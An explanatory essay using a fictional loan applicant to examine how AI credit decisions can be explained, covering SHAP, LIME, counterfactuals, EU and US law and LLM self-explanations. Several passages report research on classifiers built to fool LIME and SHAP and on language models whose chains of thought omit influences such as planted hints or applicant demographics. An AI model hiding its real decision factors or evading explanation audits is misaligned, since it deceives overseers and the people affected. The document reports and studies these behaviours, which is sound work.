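Even with sensible units and an agreed comparison, two scores can't hold everything that the four probabilities do. The following three models all give Brandt a refusal probability of 0.69, and 0.20 to a file with neither unfavourable fact:

| | Bank's model | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment alone | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Short employment alone | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
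| Score of the missed payment | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Score of the short employment | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Change that would get her the loan | A clean record | Either change | Only both together |

Model B would approve the loan if she had either a clean record or six years in the job, while Model C would require both. The scores are identical because averaging over the orders removes the interaction between the facts, and this interaction determines what Brandt could do about the refusal.

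Averaging can also hide a fact's effect completely. If a fact raises the probability by 0.2 in one order and lowers it by 0.2 in the other, its score is zero even though it changes the probability both times.

A score also doesn't reveal the rule behind it. From a score of 0.32 for the missed payment, Brandt can't tell whether an older one would have counted less or whether the amount mattered. *Signal or noise?* describes the same limitation in medicine. A highlighted part of a heartbeat curve might matter because of its height, its shape or the length of an interval, and the highlighting doesn't show which.

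Some scores are correct but misleading. Suppose the incomes in the bank's files include Christmas bonuses, and the model uses the month of the application to correct for them. The month is unrelated to whether people repay, but it gets a score because the model uses it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressors. The score would be faithful to the model, but an applicant who read that "December" had counted against her would wrongly conclude that people who apply in December are less likely to repay.

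### Disagreement and manipulation

Because the methods measure different things, they often give different answers. For the applicant with the court debt, SHAP gives each fact a score of 0.375 and LIME gives each 0.26 or 0.08, while removing one fact lowers the probability by only 0.02. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared which features popular methods ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. The methods frequently gave conflicting results, and the practitioners interviewed for the study had no principled way of choosing between them.

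Disagreement among the scores is a nuisance to a data scientist looking for mistakes in her own model, but it lets a bank choose which explanation to give someone it has refused. The bank could calculate ten sets of scores, all defensible, and send the one least likely to lead to a complaint. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) argues that this freedom makes such explanations unsuitable when the company and the recipient have opposing interests, as they often do in legal disputes.

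A dishonest company can also build a model that deceives LIME and SHAP. Slack and colleagues demonstrated one way to do this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP learn about a model by running it on altered copies of the input, which often look unlike real cases. The researchers' classifier recognised these copies and applied a harmless rule to them, but applied a discriminatory rule to real cases. The explanations therefore mentioned only harmless features. At Brandt's bank, such a model could refuse people because of their street, but judge them by their income whenever the text had words missing.

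Their experiments used tables of data, but the trick might be easier with text, since a sentence missing half its words is easy to recognise. The best protection is probably to test the model with complete, natural files that differ in one respect. Günther and colleagues cite a proof by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) that auditing explanations afterwards is hard, and work by Sharma and colleagues (2024) on developing models together with explanations that always look harmless.

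### Tests on language models

Much of this evidence comes from tabular data, images or older networks. Fewer tests use transformers that read text, and some measure the wrong thing for a court's purposes. Palikhe and colleagues describe TransSHAP, a version of SHAP for the language model BERT. In a comparison of plausibility, users slightly preferred LIME overall but liked some elements of TransSHAP's display better.

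El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) measured faithfulness in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. Using 11,000 judgments, they trained LegalBERT, a small transformer for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. They then trained it again with a penalty intended to weaken stereotypes, and compared the two versions across five random seeds.

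The penalty changed neither the accuracy nor the differences between demographic groups, but it made the SHAP explanations less faithful. With all five seeds, the highest-scoring words alone reproduced the prediction less well than before. A version of the penalty that used shuffled word pairs had the same effect, so the stereotypes were not the cause. A bank that checks its explanations once and later adjusts its model can't assume that they are still as faithful, even if every other measurement stays the same.

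The experiment also shows how easily part of a file can be lost. LegalBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and about 80% of the training documents were longer, so El Kacemi and colleagues kept only the first and last 256 tokens. A fact in the middle of a long judgment couldn't get a score because the model never received it. Current language models accept far longer texts, but a company may still shorten a file before the model receives it, and the explanation should mention any such cut.

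*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested three large language models on ten datasets. The models had to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as a book or a customer, as a bank must when two women are both named Anna Brandt. Established post-hoc methods were considerably more trustworthy than the models' own explanations, but required a prohibitive amount of computation. A hybrid method, which uses the model's own explanation as a first guess about where to look, reached similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation.

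That is the most encouraging result for attribution on large models. But beating the models' own explanations is a modest achievement if those explanations are poor, and two short records are much simpler than a loan file. A bank could probably run the calculation for the few applicants who ask for an explanation, even if it couldn't run it for everyone.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

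Better software won't remove all of these problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

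A model that looks only at the amount an applicant requests is enough to see the idea. Brandt asks for 12,000 euros and gets a refusal probability of 0.69, while the average for other applicants is 0.40. With a single feature, completeness leaves no choice, so the amount gets a score of 0.69 − 0.40 = 0.29. Now compare two such models:

| Amount requested | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000 euros | 0.63 | 0.75 |
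| 12,000 euros | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 13,000 euros | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Average for other applicants | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score | 0.29 | 0.29 |

She should ask for less with model D and, oddly, for more with model E. The score is the same for both because it compares her with people who may have requested completely different amounts, and the model's behavior at those amounts can offset any difference near hers.

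The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over a range around the person's value and that the baseline includes values outside that range. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour near the person with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size are rich enough.

Under these assumptions, no test that uses only the scores can reliably tell two kinds of nearby behaviour apart. For any such test,

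specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the test is meant to detect models in which asking for less would help. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability that it detects such a model, and specificity is the worst-case probability that it rejects a model of the opposite kind. A perfect test would score 1 on both. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, and the inequality allows no higher total.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks, none of them language models, on each of several datasets. They then tested whether each method's scores could be used to predict if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method did about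 as well as guessing.

The theorem doesn't directly cover facts that are only present or absent, like a missed payment in a text, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values. Plain gradients are still reliable for sufficiently small changes, and linear models aren't affected. The most useful option that remains is to decide exactly what one wants to know and run the model repeatedly to find out. Brandt's bank did that with four versions of her file, but it then condensed the four probabilities into two scores, which no longer contained the answer to her question.

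Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation adds to what someone already knows. Before the explanation, a person knows the output and perhaps the general type of model, so many models are still possible. An explanation can rule some of them out. They call it informative only if the remaining set is less complex, which they measure by how well models from the set can fit random labels (the Rademacher complexity). An explanation that a company invents rules out nothing, because it would be the same for any model. A true explanation can also rule out nothing, as when a company tells someone they were refused because the model's output was "refuse".

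By this standard, gradients are uninformative if all we know about the model is that it is a smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative for simpler models, such as functions whose slopes and curvature stay small, or shallow trees. A company can also add information to the explanation, for example by guaranteeing that it holds for all files within a certain distance of the one being explained. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that such methods, in their present form, would be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act.

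Their proofs concern tables of numbers, and their definition is demanding. Learning that the bank's model would approve Brandt's file with a clean record tells her almost nothing about how it treats other files, and the set of possible models may remain just as complex, but it answers her question. The result rules out getting a general understanding of a complicated model from one local explanation, which is a problem for a supervisor, but a correct answer to one precise question about one person is still possible.

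### Whether the refusal was right

Even a perfect set of scores would only describe how the model reached its decision, but Brandt may want to argue that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine whether explanations help people do that. They distinguish recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and tries to change her circumstances, from contesting, in which she tries to show that the decision was wrong.

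Freiesleben and colleagues give an example of a LIME explanation in which requesting a larger loan makes approval more likely, which conflicts with common sense. They prove that if common sense is right in this case and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, the model's probability must be wrong for somebody similar to the applicant. But it may be right for the applicant herself, or wrong for her without changing the outcome. If Brandt's true risk corresponded to 0.60 instead of 0.69, the bank would still refuse her. Almost every model makes some errors, so finding one among similar cases is weak grounds for overturning a decision. They think Shapley values do no better, because a version designed for comparing individual cases relies heavily on the model's output for people very different from the applicant.

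They propose three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 20 models on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 13 refuse Brandt while 7 approve her. Either the 13 or the 7 are wrong, so at least 35% of the models are wrong about her. Unless the bank has a good reason to prefer the model it used, she can argue that its decision has at least a 35% chance of being a mistake. Training 20 large language models from scratch would be far too expensive, but a bank that only trains an existing model further on its own past loans could repeat just that further training.

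Another kind of evidence is incorrect data. If the card company recorded Brandt's payment wrongly and the corrected file leads to approval, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without doubting its own model. Brandt can use attribution scores to decide which entries to check first. But with the comparison that gave the missed payment a score of 0.07, she would probably check her employment dates and find them correct. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend showing people the data used about them and letting them run the model on a limited number of alternatives. They argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence.

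The remaining kind is relevant information that the model never received. Suppose Brandt's new employer belongs to the same group as her old one, and she has worked for that group for nine years. This might well persuade a loan officer, but no attribution method will score it, because it isn't in her file.

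## Saying what would have changed the outcome

The bank's reruns show what would have got Brandt the loan, which SHAP scores don't. With a clean credit-card record, the probability of "refuse" falls to 0.40 and she gets the loan, but with six years in the job the probability is 0.55 and she is still refused. From the first result, the bank can give her a counterfactual explanation, which is a statement of what change in the input would have produced a different output.

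In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that companies explain an automated decision by saying what would have changed it. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. They argued that none of this requires explaining the system's internal logic.

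### Finding the nearest change

Most applicants would get a loan if they earned ten times as much, but telling them so is not much of an explanation. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that works. They search for the altered data x′ that minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, y′ is the output the person wants, and d is the distance between the two sets of data. The first term is large while the output is far from the wanted one, and the second grows as the data move away from the original. The computer repeats the search with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. Training a model involves a similar calculation, except that training adjusts the parameters and leaves the data alone.

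Which change is nearest depends on how one measures distance. Suppose Brandt could also get the loan by asking for 4,000 euros less or by earning 600 euros a month more. In plain euros, the rise in income is the smaller change. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the median value. If that is 5,000 euros for loan amounts and 400 euros for monthly incomes, the smaller loan has a distance of 4,000 / 5,000 = 0.8 and the higher income 600 / 400 = 1.5, so the smaller loan is now the nearest change.

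A bad choice of distance measure can produce absurd advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year results from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. Without scaling, one student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, although American averages normally go no higher than about 4. When the researchers scaled each number by how much it varies between students, the same student would have needed a 2.9 average and a better exam score.

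When a decision depends on a threshold, the formula can also select a change that leaves the decision the same. If Brandt's bank set y′ to 0.5, the file with six years in the job would miss the target by 0.05 and the file with a clean record by 0.10. For large values of λ, the formula would select the longer employment, even though the bank would still refuse the loan. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* avoids this problem with a version that selects the closest input among those that change the model's decision. For Brandt, that is the file with a clean record. Changing both facts would also get her the loan, but she only needs to change one.

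### Why lawyers like this form

The Court of Justice gave a statement of what would have changed the outcome as an example of a sufficiently intelligible explanation. A supervisory authority can verify such a statement by running the model on the altered file, without settling which attribution method is right. The bank doesn't have to describe the model's internals, which it couldn't do, and it reveals little of what it regards as a trade secret.

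The Dutch draft guidance lists counterfactuals alongside methods that weight the factors, such as SHAP and LIME. According to PPC Land, it also cites a 2024 Amsterdam court ruling that words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation. A bank that has rerun Brandt's file with one detail changed can avoid such words and write that the change *would* have got Brandt the loan.

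### The Finnish credit case

A counterfactual can be very useful to someone who wants to contest a decision. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit in July 2015 to a man who was trying to buy building materials online. He was in his thirties, spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated area. He had no payment defaults on record, and the company didn't look at his income. It relied on a score that awarded points for place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue, based on how often people in each group had poor credit records. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. If he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker, he would have got the credit.

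The man had a harder time discovering this than the Dutch draft suggests. According to PPC Land, the draft says he discovered it after requesting an explanation, but the company first replied that it didn't have to justify its decision, then referred to the statistical score. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year and took the case to a tribunal, which found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and threatened the company with a fine of 100,000 euros if it continued. In a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman called the ruling the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit granting.

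According to FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial regulator, the tribunal's view is that using a customer's sex in a credit decision is prohibited without exception and that using native language is particularly reprehensible. Taking age into account may be acceptable, mainly for young people.

*The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, dates the tribunal's decision to 21 March 2018. It also covers a separate complaint about the company's upper age limit for borrowers. In that case, the Ombudsman ordered the company to tell the complainant about the logic of its automated decisions.

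The counterfactual was excellent evidence of discrimination, although it was useless as advice because a man couldn't be expected to change his sex or mother tongue to buy building materials on credit. But a counterfactual can't rule discrimination out. Wachter and colleagues point out that if the nearest change that would alter the outcome includes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but if it doesn't, race may still have mattered. In their law-student example, the counterfactuals changed the race of Black students but not of white students, although the same network had assessed them all.

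A company could therefore send true counterfactuals that never mention sex. To find out whether Brandt's sex affected her refusal, someone has to rerun her file with her sex changed to male. In a table that means changing one entry, but in a page of text it means changing her first name, every "she" and perhaps a reference to maternity leave. FIN-FSA (2026) found that some Finnish lenders hadn't checked whether the criteria in their scoring models, which are much simpler than transformers, complied with equality law.

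### When the input is text

The search that Wachter and colleagues describe adjusts numbers gradually, which doesn't work for words. The usual method for text is to swap words or sentences and run the model on each new version.

No agreed distance exists for deciding which version is nearest. *An Empirical Study* uses two measures because, in its view, no single one captures how similar two texts are. One measure counts the edits:

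closeness = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text)

If we count in words, "has missed a payment" has a closeness of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 to "has never missed a payment", which means the opposite, and a closeness of 0 to "failed to pay one instalment", which means nearly the same. The other measure uses a second neural network to turn each text into a vector and then compares the vectors, so the second network's outputs also need explaining.

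Counting changed facts makes more sense than counting changed words. If Brandt's file contains 20 facts and the bank picks one alternative for each, there are 20 ways to change one fact, 190 ways to change two and 1,140 ways to change three. Testing all 1,350 versions takes 1,350 runs, or a little over two minutes at a tenth of a second per run. Exact Shapley values would need about a million runs. This search will miss any approval that requires more than three changes, but a letter listing that many would be of limited use to most people.

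The search may well find several changes that work, and the bank can then choose which to mention. Wachter and colleagues think a varied set is often more helpful than the single nearest change. They also warn that a change can be small without being realistic. Altering an image in ways people barely notice can make a network classify it quite differently, apparently because the altered image is slightly unlike any real one. Adding a few stray characters, such as semicolons, to a loan file might similarly turn a refusal into an approval, but telling Brandt this would explain nothing about Brandt's finances.

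Ordinary rewording can also affect the decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama 3.3 70B the age and education of invented Americans and asked, in 50 different wordings, whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The answers were stable except for people near the boundary between the two answers. Some of that variation may have had nothing to do with the wording, because the model also sampled its answers at random.

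That is fairly reassuring for Brandt, but a counterfactual chosen because it only just changes the outcome will lie close to the decision boundary. The bank should therefore run the altered file in several wordings, and more than once if its model's output varies between identical runs. If the clean record led to approval in all 50 of 50 wordings, the bank could safely cite it in a letter. If it led to approval in only 30, whether the letter was true would depend on how a clerk phrased the file.

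### Letting the model suggest the change

A bank could ask the model what would have changed its decision instead of searching for the answer itself. Mayne and colleagues tested this on seven language models, using three tasks about income, house prices and heart disease. Each case had only two to four facts, and each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could run a model on all of them and know exactly where its decisions changed.

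When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually suggested a change that worked but was much too large. The suggestions of the reasoning model o3 always changed its own decision, but on the heart disease task they went further than necessary by an average of half the full range of the data. When asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases.

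The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%, because most of the suggested changes were now too small. Across all the tasks and models, only 15% of the suggestions were the smallest change that worked. More capable models were not clearly better at this.

*An Empirical Study* found a much stronger effect of size. It tested ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling in size, a model's edit changed its own decision 12 percentage points more often. The two results are compatible, because changing a decision is easier than finding the smallest change that does so. A model can often reverse its decision about a film review by replacing "terrible" with "great", and the study didn't check whether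 a smaller edit would have been enough.

None of these models is recent, and newer ones may do better. Either way, the bank can test a suggestion by rerunning the decision on the altered file. If the result is still a refusal, it can discard the suggestion. If not, it can undo the edits one at a time to see which were necessary.

### A true statement can be bad advice

"With a clean record, you would have got the loan" is true of the model that refused Brandt. If the card company made a mistake, the statement is also useful, because she can have the record corrected. But if she did miss the payment, she can't go back and pay on time. She might wait until the missed payment is three years old, but the bank tested only a clean record, so it would have to run a file with the older missed payment through the model before advising her to wait.

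The rest of Brandt's file will also change in three years, whereas a counterfactual holds everything else constant. Sometimes changing one fact changes another. If she moved to a better-paid job, her income would rise, but her time in the job would go back to zero. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the effect of such changes together.

By then the bank may also have retrained or replaced its language model, which it can do at any time. Wachter and colleagues limit their advice to "the current decision-making model", and explaining a past decision doesn't commit the bank to making the same decision next year. If the bank wants Brandt to be able to rely on the letter, it has to promise to apply the same standard until a stated date.

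Another problem arises when a person has more than one reason against them and each is enough for a refusal, as with the applicant who had a missed payment and an unpaid court debt. A letter that gave the court debt as the reason would be correct, but he might then pay the debt, apply again and get another refusal because of the missed payment.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) measured how often language models write explanations with this fault. Exact rules, not the models, made the decisions. The models received the rules, the case and the outcome, and had to explain the refusal. Three of the seven rule systems covered American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four controlled access to computer systems. Arunkumar drew 420 refusals from the seven systems, half with several reasons and half with one, and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models.

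In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets of more than $100,000 and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to rule them out. The model Gemma-4-12B generated an explanation that correctly gave assets over the limit as a reason but left out the home. If the family brought their assets under the limit and reapplied, the agency would refuse them again.

An explanation passed Arunkumar's test, called recourse validity, if some change to the facts it cited could lead to approval while the person still asked for the same thing. In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had two or more reasons, naming just one of them almost never passed. The more reasons there were, the worse the models did:

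| Independent reasons for the refusal | 11 small open models | The same models, asked to name every rule | Five leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Two | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

The last row is based on only 34 refusals. For refusals with several reasons, individual models ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

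Checking whether the stated reasons were correct didn't show whether acting on them would change the outcome. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% would still have left a person who acted on them with a refusal. When Arunkumar had three language models rate whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. When the models instead rated whether acting on the explanation would work, the best one separated the explanations that would work from those that wouldn't almost perfectly, but the weakest did only modestly better than chance.

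The test is also lenient, because an explanation can pass without specifying which change would help. Arunkumar asked three of the smaller models to tell people exactly what would need to change, then applied the advice as written. The advice led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases.

Sometimes no advice can help. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons rested on facts that the applicant couldn't change, such as citizenship. Those percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't measure how often this happens to real applicants. Still, applicants should be able to learn from the letter when nothing they do will get them the benefit.

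This is a preprint by a single author. Another language model picked out which facts each explanation cited, and when Arunkumar checked 200 explanations by hand, he or she got the same result as that model on 95% of them. The larger limitation for Brandt is that her bank has no written rules to give a language model. When Arunkumar withheld the rules from Gemma-4-31B, the best of the open models, its success rate fell from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on public housing. A bank that asks a language model to explain a transformer's refusal is in much the same position, unless it first reruns the file and supplies the results.

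### Which legal requirements it meets

A counterfactual that the bank has verified is specific to Brandt because it comes from her own file. It accurately describes how the model behaves, and she can understand it without technical knowledge. It therefore meets three of the four requirements that most of the explanation laws support, at least if a court accepts that an accurate description of the model's behaviour is true to the procedure.

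Knowing what would have changed the outcome may be enough for an applicant to contest the bank's decision, depending on her objection. It helps if the record is wrong, or if the changed fact is one the bank may not lawfully use. It helps much less if she thinks the model treats one missed payment too severely, because she learns that the payment changed the outcome but not how the model treats other applicants who missed one.

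The Court also requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and comparing two files reveals little about them. According to PPC Land, the Dutch draft says an explanation for an individual should include the personal data used as factors, essential elements such as their weighting and the intermediate steps, and how the data relate to the outcome. The draft also cites a study that found no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough, so organisations may have to add other information.

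In the United States, the nearest change may leave out a reason that the lender must disclose. The nearest change for Brandt doesn't include her short employment, because the bank would have refused her even without it. But her short employment did make a refusal more likely, so it could well be one of the principal reasons that Regulation B requires the lender to disclose. According to the regulation's official interpretations, disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. As Arunkumar notes, a lender can follow that advice and still leave out a reason that will lead to the next refusal.

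A counterfactual is even less adequate for a public authority. An authority that refuses a building because its roof is too high generally has to state the rule that limits the height. Rerunning the authority's model might show that it would have approved a lower roof, but won't produce that rule.

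## Asking the model to explain itself

Instead of rerunning Brandt's file, the bank could ask its model why it refused her. The model would write a polite letter within seconds and could then answer her questions about it. This self-explanation easily meets two of the four legal requirements, since it is specific to her and she can understand it. It is much harder to establish whether the explanation is true, and it matters whether the model writes it before or after the decision.

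### Before or after the answer

In the simplest arrangement, the model first produces "refuse". The bank adds that word to the text, appends a request for reasons and runs the model again. The model generates the letter one token at a time, from probabilities that depend on the file, the refusal and the letter so far. The text of the letter cannot have influenced the decision, because the decision came first. The model's training data probably included many texts in which people justify refusing a loan, usually by citing reasons such as missed payments and short employment. The model could therefore write Brandt a sensible letter whatever had raised her score.

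In a chain of thought, the model writes out reasoning, which becomes part of its input, before it produces "refuse" or "approve". At the last position, the attention heads take in information from both the reasoning and the file, so a sentence such as "two recent warning signs make this a high risk" can make a refusal more probable.

But a fact can influence the decision without appearing in the reasoning. The attention heads can pick it up directly from the file, or it can change what the model writes about other facts. Suppose the bank switches to a model that reasons first, and Brandt's file mentions that she belongs to a small religious community. With that sentence in the file, the reasoning describes her missed payment as a serious warning. Without it, the reasoning describes the same payment as an isolated lapse. The bank can combine each version of the file with each version of the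 reasoning:

| File | Reasoning | Probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| With the sentence on religion | "A serious warning" | 0.81 |
| With the sentence on religion | "An isolated lapse" | 0.44 |
| Without it | "A serious warning" | 0.78 |
| Without it | "An isolated lapse" | 0.41 |

If the chain of thought stays the same, the sentence on religion moves the probability by only 0.03, while changing the chain of thought moves it by 0.37. So the decision depends heavily on the chain of thought, but the chain of thought doesn't explain the refusal, because it leaves out why the missed payment looked so serious.

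Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and the effect on the answer differed substantially from task to task, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. Asking for reasons can also change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which a request for an explanation affected the accuracy of the answers. A bank that adds "give your reasons" to the instruction at the end of its prompt has therefore changed its lending procedure, whereas a request made after the decision can't affect that decision.

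### Planted hints

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is complete by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues suggested an answer in the prompt, for example by attributing it to an expert, and the models' answers shifted towards it. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the reasoning did not mention the suggestion.

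*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) repeated the test on models trained to write long chains of thought. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a chain of thought is not more trustworthy because it is long and looks thorough.

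Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights, several released between late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as an answer the user favoured or a visual pattern, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training predicted this share better than its number of parameters. Across all the models, the reasoning acknowledged a user's suggested answer in only 53.9% of cases.

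These percentages depend on how researchers classify the cases. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on what the hint says. Cornish and Rogers, whose experiment Young describes, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

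Many reasoning models write their chain of thought in a separate section and then give a visible answer with a short justification. In a simple keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives a breakdown of 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
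|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

A keyword count can overstate how often models acknowledge the hint's influence, because it includes chains of thought that only repeat the hint. Young concludes that the models recognise this influence and suppress it in the answer. The visible answer may also omit the hint because it gives reasons why the answer is correct, and "the user suggested it" is not such a reason. Either way, a letter to Brandt would resemble the visible answer more than the chain of thought, so it would be more likely to leave something out. A bank whose model reasons before answering should therefore keep a record of that reasoning.

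The newest models in these experiments date from around the beginning of 2026, and later models may not do better. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become less monitorable, which makes it less useful for checking the model.

### Loan files that differ in one sentence

Loan applications don't have the right answer planted in them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Brandt's situation, in which seven models acted as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications.

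A separate language model first read 30 of the applications and proposed attributes that might affect the decisions. For each attribute, the researchers generated two versions of an application, such as one mentioning a minority religion and one mentioning a majority religion. The model under test wrote its reasoning and a decision for each. Another language model then checked whether the reasoning cited the attribute as a factor.

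A model's decisions may vary for reasons other than religion, so Arcuschin and colleagues compared how often the decision changed in each direction. Suppose that, of 2,500 applicants, 224 got the loan only with the minority religion and 132 only with the majority religion. The difference is 92 applicants, or about 3.7%, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. But nobody could be certain that religion decided any particular one of the 224 cases, because the 132 changes in the other direction suggest that many decisions were unstable anyway.

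One study found that Claude Sonnet 4 favored applicants from minority religions by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision changed, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the reasoning for the refusal treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the reasoning for the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by good credit.

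The study counted an attribute as hidden if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions. The hidden effects in the loan task were:

| Attribute that raised approvals | Size in percentage points | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 1.5 to 2.8 | Five |
| Good English | 2.1 to 4.8 | Three |
| Formal tone | 3.3 to 4.4 | Two |
| Ethnic minority | 2.0 to 6.0 | Two |
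| Minority religion | 3.7 | One |

As in the Finnish case, men were at a disadvantage. These effects are much smaller than the effect of Brandt's missed payment, but a lender generally may not use a person's sex or ethnicity at all, so even a small effect is a serious problem.

An attribute can still do harm when the study doesn't count it as hidden. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographic details in its reasoning, and in loan cases it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The study counted this as citing the attribute. If the detail did affect the decision, calling it irrelevant would be worse than not mentioning it, because a reader would be falsely reassured.

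Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. The method detected 34 of 40 such biases. However, it can find only the attributes that someone proposes. An edit may also change more than intended, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for reasons like this.

### Whether self-explanations predict decisions

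A self-explanation can leave out a small influence and still describe the main ones well. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-explanations help an observer predict what a model will do. They used 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and seven sets of cases on topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover.

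The observers were five other language models. They saw a case, the model's answer and a second real case that differed in one or two facts, and had to predict the answer to the second case, first without the model's explanation and then with it. There were 7,000 such pairs. The measure is

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. This gain of 9.55 points is about 35% of the 27.5 points they needed to reach perfect prediction. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

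That is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how a model decides. But the observers, none of which was a person, still got about 18 of every 100 predictions about GPT-5.2 wrong. The two strongest observers gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, because they predicted better without the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 5.8% of pairs for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve.

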